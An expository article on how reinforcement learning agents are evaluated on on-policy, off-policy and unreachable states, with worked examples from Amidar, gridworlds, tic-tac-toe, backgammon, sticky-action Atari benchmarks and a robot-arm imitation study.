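# On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states in the evaluation of agents

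## States, policies and training experience

On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states are three kinds of situation in which a researcher can test an agent, a program that acts repeatedly and whose actions affect what it faces next. An agent reaches on-policy states through its own behaviour. Off-policy states are those it would reach only by behaving differently. Unreachable states cannot be reached from the start by any behaviour, though the rules still determine what would happen in them. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed this division in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and "deep" means that a neural network does the learning. Such agents had achieved impressive scores in video games, but those scores do not show that the agents understood the games,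 because an agent that always starts from the same opening and plays in its own way meets only a small part of what a game can contain.

### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of the setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a set of start states, in which training episodes begin. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s, and R assigns a number to the outcome. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so that the state and the action together determine the probabilities of what comes next.

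Witty and colleagues worked with Amidar, an Atari 2600 game that resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it traverses each one. Five enemies move along the same grid, and contact with any of them ends the episode. The player's position alone is not a Markov state, because whether a step to the left is safe depends on the enemies, and whether it earns reward depends on which segments the player has already traversed. The agents trained on a version with five movement actions and deterministic transitions. A score increase of any size gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The player and enemies always begin in the same places, so there is a single start state.

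A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. It may name one action or give each action a probability. The policy, the start states and the transition function together determine how often each state comes up, so an agent with a different policy will meet different states. This does not happen when training an image classifier, for example, because the classifier's guesses have no effect on which picture comes next.

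### Three values of a state

The return from a state is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects from there onward. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent receives a reward of 1 on each of the next three steps and nothing afterwards, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

Three values of the same state are easy to confuse. The predicted value, v̂(s), is the return the agent estimates it will get from state s. The obtained value, vπ(s), is the average return the agent gets when it follows its policy π from s. An evaluator can measure this by putting the agent in s and letting it play. The optimal value, v⋆(s), is the highest average return that any policy could get from s.

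In many agents, predictions also determine behaviour. Witty and colleagues tested deep Q-networks, which take the screen as input and estimate, for each available action, the return the agent will get if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Bad estimates can therefore lead directly to bad moves, but the agent will still choose correctly if the network overestimates the return of every action by the same amount.

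Two differences between these values matter for testing. Value estimate error (VEE) is the predicted value minus the obtained value, and the shortfall from the optimum is the optimal value minus the obtained value. If the best possible policy would get 40 from some board, an agent that predicts 38 and gets 12 has a VEE of 26 and a shortfall of 28. An agent that predicts 12 and gets 12 has the same shortfall but a VEE of 0. When enemies have closed in from both sides and nothing more can be earned, every agent gets 0, which is also the optimum, so only the predictions can show whether an agent has registered the danger.

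The optimal value is seldom known, so Witty and colleagues compared agents by total accumulated reward (TAR), the undiscounted sum of rewards from a given state onward. Two agents that start from the same state face the same optimum, so the one that collects more reward has come closer to it. Some agents also have no predicted value. For example, a robot controller that copies human movements may output only movements, so an evaluator has to judge it by what it achieves.

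### Latent state and observation

In the game Amidar, the latent state consists of the player's position, each enemy's position and direction, and which segments are filled. The agent does not receive this state directly. It observes a block of greyscale pixel values from the current frame and the three before it, because a single frame would not show which way anything was moving. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) express this relation as a function φ from states to observations. A decision process with such a function is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, and the policy must choose actions based on φ(s) rather than s.

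The literature uses the word "state" inconsistently. The standard specification of Amidar as a Markov decision process defines the state as the block of pixels, and Witty and colleagues trained their agents on that specification. Yet their account of which states are reachable depends on the latent variables. It must, because there are vastly more possible arrangements of pixels than situations in the game, and most arrangements depict no situation. Nobody can fault an agent for its response to a screen of random dots, since the rules of Amidar make no move there better than another.

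It also matters whether an experimenter changes the pixels or the latent state. An adversarial attack usually alters a few pixels to mislead the network and leaves the player, the enemies and the track where they were. An intervention changes the latent state, for instance by filling in one segment before play begins, and the pixels change only because the game draws the new situation. A failure after an adversarial attack suggests a weakness in how the agent reads the screen. The cause is less clear after an intervention, because the agent may have misread the new board or may have read it correctly but never learned what to do there.

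### Why held-out data fall short

In supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples, the standard check is a held-out test set. The researcher sets some of the examples aside, trains on the rest and measures the error on both. Kirk and colleagues give the usual measure, the generalisation gap:

gap = average loss on the test data − average loss on the training data

A model that guesses at random has a gap of zero between training and test performance, so a small gap alone does not show that a model is good. The gap is still a good check against memorising if the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. The model does not affect which examples are in either set.

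It was long customary in reinforcement learning to train and test agents in the same environments, as Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They built CoinRun, a game with program-generated levels, so that some levels could be used for training and others for testing. Their agents overfitted even to surprisingly large sets of training levels. Held-out levels have since become a common design. In Procgen, a later suite of generated games, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless found in 2023 that much research still evaluated policies in exactly the environment they were trained in. They also cautioned that when a program generates everything, the experimenter has little control over what differs between levels, which limits how precise the research can be.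 Testing on new levels is also limited because the agent still visits only the states its own policy leads it to.

Witty and colleagues considered and rejected a test closer to the supervised procedure, in which the researcher withholds a tenth of the agent's recorded experience in one environment from training and tests the agent's predictions on that tenth. Because the agent's policy determined what was recorded, this tests only how well the agent uses experience it has already collected. If an Amidar player spent all its training in the lower left corner of the board, the withheld data would come from that corner too. The agent might predict them perfectly, but this would not show that its policy works on the rest of the board. More data collected the same way would not help, because the problem is the agent's limited exploration, which the test does not measure.

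When no further interaction is possible, as in offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed dataset), such a split may be the only available check. Such splits are still uncommon there. According to *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), standard offline algorithms often perform a fixed number of updates and output the final policy without validating it.

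An agent's exploration also affects what it learns from its data. In an example from *Explore-Go* (2024), a policy can learn a background colour instead of the task if the training states happen to pair that colour with a correct action. An agent that trained on all the states it could reach met more combinations of colour and action, and it coped with colours it had never seen. Testing on withheld data from the narrower training would not have exposed the reliance on colour, because the withheld data contains the same pairing. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that even when the environment is unchanged, the states an agent visits at test time are not exactly the same as those it explored in training.

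The most direct measurement of the problem comes from robotics, with agents trained on data they did not gather themselves. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of controller to imitate a human operator who used a low-cost robot arm to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The training sets ranged from 12 to 200 demonstrations, and another 25 were held out. Cowling then compared each controller's error on the held-out demonstrations (how far its movements departed from the operator's) with its success in 930 attempts on the real arm.

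Within each kind of controller, lower held-out error went with more success, but no more strongly than the number of training demonstrations alone would have produced. Between kinds, higher error went with more success, with a rank correlation of +0.90 at 200 demonstrations. The controller with the lowest held-out error in the study, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Part of this reversal is an artefact, because Cowling measured the errors of different controllers over different lengths of time, and errors grow with distance into the future. Two of the controllers, SmolVLA and π0.5, can be compared like for like. At 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%.

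Nearly all of that difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its rest position, the most common failure in the study. This ended 47% of SmolVLA's attempts and 96% of those by the low-error Diffusion Policy controller. The held-out demonstrations could not have revealed the failure, because every recording starts with the arm briefly idle in its rest position and the operator then moves it. When Cowling cut the idle openings from the training data, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, an improvement that the held-out scores had not predicted.

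Among the attempts in which SmolVLA's arm did start, the held-out error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81. It seems to have measured how well the controller continues a task already under way, which is what the demonstrations show. These figures come from one author, one arm and one task, and they may well differ elsewhere. The error missed the failures to start because the held-out states came from the operator's policy, while the controller had to act in states that its own policy produced, and this reason does not depend on the particular figures.

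### Two uses of "off-policy"

Most of the literature uses "off-policy" to describe a way of using data. In off-policy learning, an agent learns about one policy, the target policy, from experience produced by another, the behaviour policy. Deep Q-networks, for example, estimate the value of always taking the action that looks best, while taking some random actions to explore.

Off-policy evaluation has the narrower aim of estimating how well a target policy would perform, again from data that a possibly different policy generated. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and note its appeal in fields such as healthcare and education, where trying out a bad policy can harm people. One family of methods reweights the recorded runs. Suppose that the target policy always goes left, and that the recorded policy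 went left or right on the toss of a fair coin. Two lefts in a row are certain under the target policy and had a probability of 1/4 under the recorded one, so a two-step run with two lefts gets a weight of 4. Any run with a right turn gets a weight of 0. The weighted returns then average out to the value of the target policy. This works only if the recorded policy had some chance of taking every action that the target policy would take. If nobody ever went left in the records, the method can't estimate the target policy's value, which is the same problem as with the lower left corner of the Amidar board.

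Witty and colleagues use "off-policy" to describe states, and this report does the same unless it says otherwise. A state is off-policy for an agent if some player could reach it from the start but the agent, following its own policy, does not. This definition does not depend on how the agent learned. A deep Q-network learns off-policy, for example, but an evaluator can test it entirely on on-policy states. Testing an agent in an off-policy state also differs from off-policy evaluation, which estimates an agent's return from another player's records. In the test, the evaluator puts the agent in the state and lets it play.

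## On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states defined

How often an agent reaches a state can range from every episode to one in ten billion, so a definition of "on-policy" needs a cutoff. Witty and colleagues used a probability threshold in 2018. Their 2021 journal version, in *Applied AI Letters*, keeps the same division into three kinds of state.

### The partition

Let Pr(s | π) be the probability that an agent meets state s at some point in an episode, if it begins in a start state and follows policy π. Let Π be the set of all policies, and let α be a small positive number. The sign ∖ means "without". Then:

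Reachable = {s : Pr(s | π′) > α for at least one policy π′ in Π}

On-policy = {s : Pr(s | π) > α}, where π is the policy of the tested agent

Off-policy = Reachable ∖ On-policy

Unreachable = S ∖ Reachable

The tested agent's policy is in Π, so every on-policy state is reachable, and each state in S is either on-policy, off-policy or unreachable. In the original wording, reachable states are those an agent encounters by following "any" policy in Π. Here "any" must mean "at least one". If it meant "every", all reachable states would be on-policy for whichever agent was tested, and no state could be off-policy.

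The on-policy and off-policy sets both depend on π, so retraining the agent can move states from one to the other. The set of unreachable states depends only on the start states and the transition function, so retraining doesn't change it.

The set S contains only states for which the transition function is defined, so which states it includes depends on the claim being made. For a claim about Amidar, the function has to cover the positions of the player and the enemies, while for a claim about all Atari games it would also have to cover the position of the paddle in Breakout. Witty and colleagues class a change to the function itself, such as a new rule for how the enemies move, as transfer learning, in which an agent applies what it has learned to a different problem. Such a change does not produce an unreachable state of the old game.

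They illustrate the partition with a gridworld, a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent starts every episode in the same cell. It can step right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Every action moves it one column to the right, so after n steps it is n columns to the right of its start and at most n rows above or below it. The cells it can reach therefore form a triangle that widens to the right. A cell one column to the right of the start and three rows up is outside the triangle, because climbing three rows takes three diagonal steps, which would put the agent three columns to the right.

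The on-policy cells are those on the agent's path, one in each column. The rest of the triangle is off-policy, except for any cells that a wall cuts off. The upper left and lower left corners are unreachable, as is a patch just behind a wall in the lower part of the board. An agent placed in the upper left corner can still walk to the goal. The same rules apply there as elsewhere, and the corner is unreachable only because the agent's starting position is fixed.

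### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

Witty and colleagues define a standard of performance for each of the three sets, using two more small positive numbers. δ limits the error in the agent's value estimates, and β limits its shortfall from the optimum. They also use three action values. The obtained value qπ(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, q̂(s, a) is the agent's estimate of that return, and q⋆(s, a) is the return if it takes a and then plays optimally.

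- An agent has high **repetition** performance if |v̂(s) − vπ(s)| < δ and v⋆(s) − vπ(s) < β for every on-policy state s.
- It has high **interpolation** performance if |q̂(s, a) − qπ(s, a)| < δ and q⋆(s, a) − qπ(s, a) < β for every off-policy state s and every action a.
- It has high **extrapolation** performance if it meets the interpolation conditions for every unreachable state s and every action a.

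Researchers test repetition whenever they run a trained agent in its training environment. Witty and colleagues call it the weakest of these capabilities and observe that much work implicitly relied on it.

Off-policy and unreachable states face a stricter condition than on-policy ones, because the estimates must be right for every action, including those that the agent would reject. Suppose that an agent on an off-policy board correctly goes left, but underestimates the return from going right by more than δ. It plays well and still fails. In exchange, the condition limits how badly an agent can choose. Let a be the action with the highest estimate, which the agent takes, and let b be any other action. Then

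qπ(s, a) > q̂(s, a) − δ ≥ q̂(s, b) − δ > qπ(s, b) − 2δ

so no alternative can be better by 2δ or more. Adding the condition on optimality gives v⋆(s) − vπ(s) < β + 2δ. With δ = 1 and β = 2, for example, the agent's return from any such state is less than 4 below the best possible.

Because these definitions include the words "for every", it is easy to show that an agent fails to meet them and hard to confirm that it does. An agent that blunders in a single off-policy state does not have high interpolation performance, but a good average over a thousand sampled states doesn't show how the agent performs in the rest.

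The definitions also assume that the agent explicitly produces value estimates, as Witty, Lee and colleagues state in *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a short workshop version of the paper. If an agent outputs only actions, the conditions with δ have no meaning and an evaluator can use only those with β. This barely affects the partition, which does not refer to values. Witty and colleagues also allow other measures, such as squared error instead of absolute error, and recommend applying whatever performance metric the researcher prefers to each of the three sets.

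### What an evaluator can measure

Checking the definitions directly would require knowing the optimal values and doing a separate run for every action in every state. Witty and colleagues instead measured value estimate error (VEE) and total accumulated reward (TAR). An evaluator can get both by recording the agent's value estimate for a state and letting the agent play on from there.

VEE replaces the δ condition. Its sign shows whether the agent expects too much or too little, but errors of +10 and −10 average to zero even though each violates a δ of 5. VEE also covers only the action the agent picks, so in Amidar, which has five movement actions, it leaves four estimates per state unchecked.

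TAR replaces the condition that involves β. It is not discounted, so it can rank two agents differently from the values in the definitions. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 1 on its first step and another earns 2 on its eleventh. The second agent has the higher TAR, but with a discount factor of 0.9 its return is 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, compared with 1 for the first.

A more serious limitation is that TAR depends on how much reward is available. A total of 5 may be excellent on a nearly finished board and poor on an empty one. Witty and colleagues therefore trained additional benchmark agents directly on each kind of modified start, to see what an agent could earn there with practice. A benchmark agent's score is a lower bound on the optimum, since a better policy may exist. If the tested agent falls 20 points short of the benchmark, it falls at least 20 points short of the optimum.

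### An agent with a lookup table

The case for testing on unreachable states relies on the example of an agent that learns by filling in a table. The agent stores a separate number for each state-action pair, |S| × |A| in all, and each experience changes only the number for that pair. A neural network computes its estimates from shared weights, so experience in one state also changes its estimates for others.

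Suppose the agent with the table explores the gridworld until it has tried every action in every reachable cell many times. Its estimates there approach the optimal values, and it meets the conditions for repetition and interpolation however small δ and β are. In the unreachable cells, the table still contains its initial values. If these were zeros, all three actions tie and the agent picks one arbitrarily. Witty and colleagues write that most observers would not say this agent generalises, yet it fails only the extrapolation test. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* about new start positions within the reachable set. A policy that completely overfits to the reachable states would handle these positions perfectly, so they put "generalization" in quotation marks.

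This argument shows that an agent can pass the interpolation test without generalising. But it applies only to worlds small enough to visit in full, so it doesn't show that every agent that passes has merely filled in a table. The 88 segments of the Amidar board alone allow 2⁸⁸ patterns of filled and unfilled track, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Even if only one pattern in a billion could arise in play, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ of them, far more than the 50 million or so actions it took for the baseline agent's training reward to converge. No agent could fill in a table for Amidar by visiting every state. An agent that did well on a broad sample of off-policy boards would almost certainly be applying what it had learned on some boards to others it had never encountered.

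Success on unreachable states does not prove that an agent has learned anything. A program that searches through all possible continuations of a tic-tac-toe game needs no training, yet it would choose well on every board the rules cover. Witty and colleagues deliberately wrote definitions that treat the trained agent as a finished object, whatever data went into it.

### Tic-tac-toe in numbers

Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe is empty or contains a cross or a nought, so the board has 3⁹ = 19,683 configurations. If crosses moves first, the players alternate and play stops at three in a row, then 5,478 of these are reachable, including finished games. An agent that plays crosses has to choose a move in 2,423 of the reachable states.

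Now suppose the agent always makes the same move on the same board. It makes its one opening move on the empty grid, and the opponent has 8 possible replies, so the agent faces at most 8 different boards on its second turn. It has one answer to each, the opponent then has 6 possible replies, and so on.

| Turn of crosses | Marks on the board | Reachable boards | Upper limit for one fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
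| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 72 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 756 | 48 |
| 4 | 6 | 1,372 | 192 |
| 5 | 8 | 222 | 384 |
| All | | 2,423 | 633 |

At the fourth turn, the board holds three crosses and three noughts, which can be arranged in 9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680 ways. The crosses already form a line in 160 of these arrangements and the noughts do in 160, with 12 arrangements counted in both groups. Play continues only if neither player has a line, which leaves 1,680 − 160 − 160 + 12 = 1,372 reachable boards.

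The limit of 633 is higher than it needs to be because it counts sequences of replies, and sequences that place the same noughts in a different order can end in the same board. On the fifth turn, only 222 different boards are possible. Replacing 384 with 222 lowers the limit to 471. So at least 1,952 of the 2,423 boards, about four in five, are off-policy for any agent with fixed moves, however well it plays.

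Here is one board of each kind for an agent that always opens in the centre. It is crosses' turn on all three.

```
On-policy        Off-policy       Unreachable

O  .  .          X  .  .          X  .  .
.  X  .          .  O  .          .  X  .
.  .  .          .  .  .          .  .  .
```

In the left board, the agent has opened in the centre and the opponent has replied with a nought in the corner. The middle board arises when crosses opens in the corner, which other players do but this agent does not. The right board has two crosses and no noughts, which cannot happen when players take turns. The agent still has a best move there, because a third cross in the bottom right corner wins at once.

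In ordinary play, the evaluator can tell whose turn it is by counting the marks. This doesn't work on the unreachable board, so the evaluator has to specify the turn as part of the state. If it were noughts' turn, they would need to play in the same corner to block.

An unreachable state can be closer to an agent's experience than an off-policy one, because the definitions don't depend on distance. The unreachable board above differs from the on-policy one in a single square, while the off-policy board differs from every board this agent meets in at least two. The names "interpolation" and "extrapolation" misleadingly suggest that unreachable states are further away, because in statistics interpolation means estimating between known data points and extrapolation means estimating beyond them.

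### The opponent's part in the definition

The counts so far assume that the opponent may make any legal reply. For an agent that plays crosses, the opponent is part of the transition function. The agent moves, the opponent replies, and the next state is the board the agent then faces. The set Π contains only the agent's possible policies, which don't control the noughts.

An opponent that always takes the first free square, reading from left to right and top to bottom, has exactly one reply to each of the nine openings for crosses, so only 9 of the 72 boards on the second turn can arise. The other 63 are unreachable against this opponent, although the rules allow them. The off-policy board shown above is one of them, because this opponent would answer a cross in the top left corner with a nought beside it, not in the centre. An agent with fixed moves meets at most five boards in total against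 this opponent.

For a game-playing agent, a label such as "off-policy" is therefore incomplete until the evaluator names the opponent. Strictly speaking, a new opponent changes the transition function, so a test against it counts as transfer learning. The evaluator can avoid this by assuming an opponent that might play any legal reply, as in the count of 2,423. This is harder if an agent trains against copies of itself, because the opponent's policy changes throughout training and the sets change with it.

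### Rare states and the threshold

In games with dice, the threshold α can classify positions from ordinary play as unreachable. Backgammon players move their pieces according to the roll of two dice. A particular roll that is not a double, such as a six and a one, has probability 1/18, so five given rolls of this kind in a row have probability 1/18⁵, or 1 in 1,889,568. A position that requires those rolls in that order can't be more probable than this under any policy, because players don't control the dice. If α is one in a million, the position counts as unreachable, even though it occurs a few turns into a normal game. If α is one in a thousand, three such rolls are enough, at 1 in 5,832. Some positions can arise from several sequences of rolls, which raises their probability somewhat, but further rolls soon outweigh this.

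The problem is general, because an agent that passes through at most H states per episode visits at most H different ones. The probabilities Pr(s | π), summed over all states, are therefore at most H, so fewer than H/α states can have a probability above α. If an agent has 30 turns in a game and α is one in a thousand, fewer than 30,000 positions can be on-policy for it, however many different positions occur across its games. Start states can also fall below the threshold. If an environment draws each episode's start from 10,000 equally likely states, each has a probability of 0.0001 of being drawn. With the same α, a start state that the agent cannot also reach from elsewhere would count as unreachable.

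The agent may already have encountered such a state in training. Suppose training consists of five million backgammon games in which both sides always make the moves that lead to the position described above when the five rolls come up. The position then has about a 93% chance of occurring in at least one game.

None of this affects the definitions in Amidar, which has deterministic transitions and a single start state. A policy that always picks the same action in a given state therefore reaches any particular state with probability 0 or 1, so every α between 0 and 1 produces the same sets.

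The obvious remedy is to count a state as reachable if its probability is above zero. On a poster with the same title as the workshop version, Witty, Lee and colleagues leave out α and refer simply to states that an agent can encounter. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) define a state as reachable if some sequence of actions from the training start states has a non-zero probability of ending in it.

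They use this to show that no action can take an agent out of the reachable set. If an agent can get from the start to s, and from s to s′, then it can get from the start to s′. This no longer holds when α is positive. In the backgammon example with an α of one in a thousand, a position that requires two given rolls has a probability of 1/324 and counts as reachable, but the next roll leads to a position that counts as unreachable.

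Even a threshold of zero is too high for continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, because the probability of reaching one exact combination of angles is normally zero. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore count a continuous state as reachable if some sequence of actions gets arbitrarily close to it.

A threshold of zero would not work for separating on-policy from off-policy states, because many agents keep some randomness in their behaviour. If an agent takes a random action 5% of the time and has five actions, it takes any particular action it does not prefer with probability 0.01. It takes ten specified actions of this kind in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰, which is still above zero, so every reachable state would be on-policy and none would be off-policy. It therefore makes sense to use zero for reachability and a positive threshold only for what the agent's own policy does.

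Dice still cause a problem, since an ordinary backgammon position from the agent's own games would now count as off-policy just because the rolls were improbable. An evaluator could avoid this by dividing the agent's probability of reaching the state by the highest probability that any policy achieves, which cancels out the luck of the dice. Suppose only one sequence of moves and rolls leads to a position. The ratio is 1 if the agent always makes the required moves, and 0.001 if it makes one of them only once in a thousand times. The highest achievable probability is hard to compute outside small games, so in practice an evaluator would usually have to estimate the ratio roughly.

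### Reachable states and visited states

An agent may have encountered off-policy states during training, because agents explore and their policies change as they learn. The agent that now always opens in the centre may have opened in the corner thousands of times earlier in training, in which case it has often encountered the off-policy board shown above. On-policy states can also be new to an agent. In backgammon, a trained agent's own play soon leads to positions that never came up in training.

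An evaluator with complete training records could check which states an agent had visited. Witty and colleagues point out that evaluators may have the training environment but not the training episodes, for example because the technology is proprietary. A good result in an off-policy state is then ambiguous, because the agent may have coped with a new situation or may have practised this one. If the state is unreachable in the strict sense, with a threshold of zero, the evaluator can rule out practice. To do this, the evaluator needs to know only the environment's rules and the states in which training began.

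That knowledge has to be correct, though. If the developer also started some training episodes from edited boards, then those boards, and everything that can follow from them, were reachable in training. The guarantee also covers only the latent state, not what the agent observes. If an evaluator rearranged a face-down deck into an order that the game's shuffling procedure could never produce, the state would be new, but the agent would see the same card backs as always.

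### Unreachable starts from a familiar distribution

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer studied agents that train on a limited number of tasks and then face others. They used a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, in which the agent has to reach a goal. Episodes differ in the agent's starting cell and direction, the goal's location and the layout of the doorways. The agent can walk and turn, but it can't move the goal or the doorways. Two states are therefore reachable from each other if and only if they share the same layout and goal location.

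They used 40 start states for training. To create reachable test starts, they changed only the agent's position and direction in each of the 40. To create unreachable ones, they replaced the doorway layout in these new starts with one that did not occur in training. A new start position can therefore still be reachable. The 2024 paper by Weltevrede and colleagues gives another example, taken from Jiang and colleagues, in which an agent always trains from the top left corner of a grid and is tested from the lower left. A lookup table covering the whole grid would pass that test.

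Weltevrede and colleagues distinguish "unreachable" from "out-of-distribution". In their setting, the same random process draws the training and test tasks, so an unreachable test start is in-distribution with respect to that process, even though no training episode could contain it. By contrast, the original Amidar game has only one start state, so a board edited to begin with a segment filled in has probability zero both as a start and as a later state.

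The formulas of Witty and colleagues refer to a set of possible start states without specifying how wide it is. If the set contains every layout that the random process can generate, a layout withheld from training is itself a start state and, with a zero threshold, on-policy. If the set contains only the 40 training starts, the same layout is unreachable. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer avoid the ambiguity by naming the training starts in their definition. Using the training starts also fits the aim of Witty and colleagues, who wanted states that the agent could not have encountered during training.

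In larger environments, researchers cannot list the reachable states, so they have to argue from the rules. *Explore-Go* treats all test levels in Procgen as unreachable on the grounds that the space of possible levels is so large and diverse. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about the games rather than a calculated result.

An agent that starts in an unreachable state may also move into reachable ones. Weltevrede and colleagues set aside environments where this can happen, but the gridworld of Witty and colleagues is one of them. From the cell one column along and three rows up, two steps to the right lead into the triangle. If the agent with the lookup table started in that cell, it would move arbitrarily, because its entries there are all zero. If it stepped right twice, it would enter cells where its table is correct, and if the goal were still within range, it would go there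 and collect the full reward. TAR would then be as high as possible. The only sign that the table contained nothing about the starting cell would be its value estimate, which would be zero even though the agent went on to earn a reward.

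## On-policy states and what a good score on them shows

Researchers usually evaluate a trained agent by running it for several episodes from its start states and averaging the rewards it collects. Except for rare chance events, every state in such a test is on-policy. For some purposes, this is the best test available.

### What the average score measures

Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. An episode that begins in s₀ and continues with a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on then has the probability

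Pr(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₀, a₀, s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₁, a₁, s₂) × …

The expected score is the sum of the total rewards of all possible episodes, each weighted by the probability of that episode. An evaluator estimates it by averaging the total reward over many episodes.

An agent's average test score predicts how well it will do in use if it works in the same environment, from the same start states, with a policy that no longer changes. Every episode is then as likely in use as it was in the test. Random disturbances don't spoil the prediction if they also occur in the test, because they are part of the transition function T. The prediction can fail if something new pushes the agent off course, or if the agent has to take over partway through another agent's run.

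When these conditions hold, a test on other states would predict performance less well. For example, one Amidar agent might play its usual route perfectly but be helpless elsewhere, while another plays moderately well from any board. Someone who only wants high scores from the standard opening should pick the first, but the second would have a higher average score on edited boards.

Even then, a finite test leaves some doubt. An agent that fails in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 episodes without a failure. The choice of which score to report can also mislead. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a review of evaluation practice on Atari games, describes how many researchers tested an agent repeatedly during training and kept the best version. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the chosen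 version needs a second, independent test.

### Defects that leave the score unchanged

The formula includes the policy's choices only for states that occur in the episode. Two policies that act alike in every state the first one visits therefore have the same expected score, however differently they act elsewhere. In tic-tac-toe, at least four in five boards are off-policy for an agent with fixed moves. Replacing its moves on all of those boards with the worst legal ones would not change its results against any opponent.

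This shows only that a defective policy can score highly. A network with shared weights may also behave well in states it never visits, but this has to be tested.

### Memorised action sequences

In a deterministic game, an agent can score well without using any information from the screen. The original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games, started each game in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always had the same outcome. A fixed list of actions that once earned a high score would therefore earn it every time.

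Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an algorithm that exploits this. It stores the histories it has tried as a tree and follows the best one found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Since nothing in the game is random, a single trial shows what an action leads to. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

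To make such memorising harder, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A plan of 20 actions, each different from the one before, then runs exactly as intended with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. They trained the Brute and a deep Q-network (DQN) on five games with and without sticky actions, and recorded the average score over the last 100 episodes of training.

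| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, an evaluator going by the deterministic scores would have preferred the Brute. But both algorithms trained from scratch with sticky actions, so the table doesn't show how an agent trained in a deterministic game performs when randomness is suddenly added. An earlier comparison by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to showing this. In it, evolved neural networks that had memorised the deterministic games did significantly worse under several mild forms of randomness.

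Sticky actions make ordinary evaluation stricter because the random repeats lead the agent into many more states while it follows its own policy. Starting each episode with a random number of idle steps does much less, because the game is still deterministic afterwards and algorithms like the Brute still perform well. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned sticky actions on by default, but according to *First return, then explore* (2020), many recent papers still relied on idle starts. High Atari scores don't require determinism, though. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) outperformed the human baseline with sticky actions in both training and evaluation.

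Neural networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can also memorise routes. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which it could see its own position but not the walls or the goal. The agent learned these mazes by memorising routes through them, but on new mazes it never did better than the random policy it had started with.

### The Frozen T-Maze

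An agent that responds to its observations can still respond to the wrong ones. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe how an agent's own policy can cause this, and call the effect policy confounding. The policy acts as a confounder, which in statistics is something that influences two variables and so creates a correlation between them even when neither affects the other.

Their main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at its far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal is correct. After that, it observes only its location, but it can remember earlier observations. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

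An agent that wanders at random has to remember the signal, because it can't tell from its location which goal is correct. As it improves, it may settle on one short route for each signal, moving up at the start after green and down after purple. It is then on the upper path only when the signal was green, so it can choose the right goal from its location alone.

A simplified calculation shows that remembering the signal becomes less useful as the agent's first move becomes more reliable. The calculation assumes that the two signals are equally likely, that the agent makes the correct first move with probability p, and that it then stays on its path. On the upper path, the signal was green with probability p. If the agent goes to the green goal without consulting its memory, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With the signal in memory it could get 1, ignoring any penalty for extra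 steps. Remembering is therefore worth 2(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.02 when p is 0.99. When p is 1 it is worth nothing, so the agent's rewards give it no reason to retain the signal.

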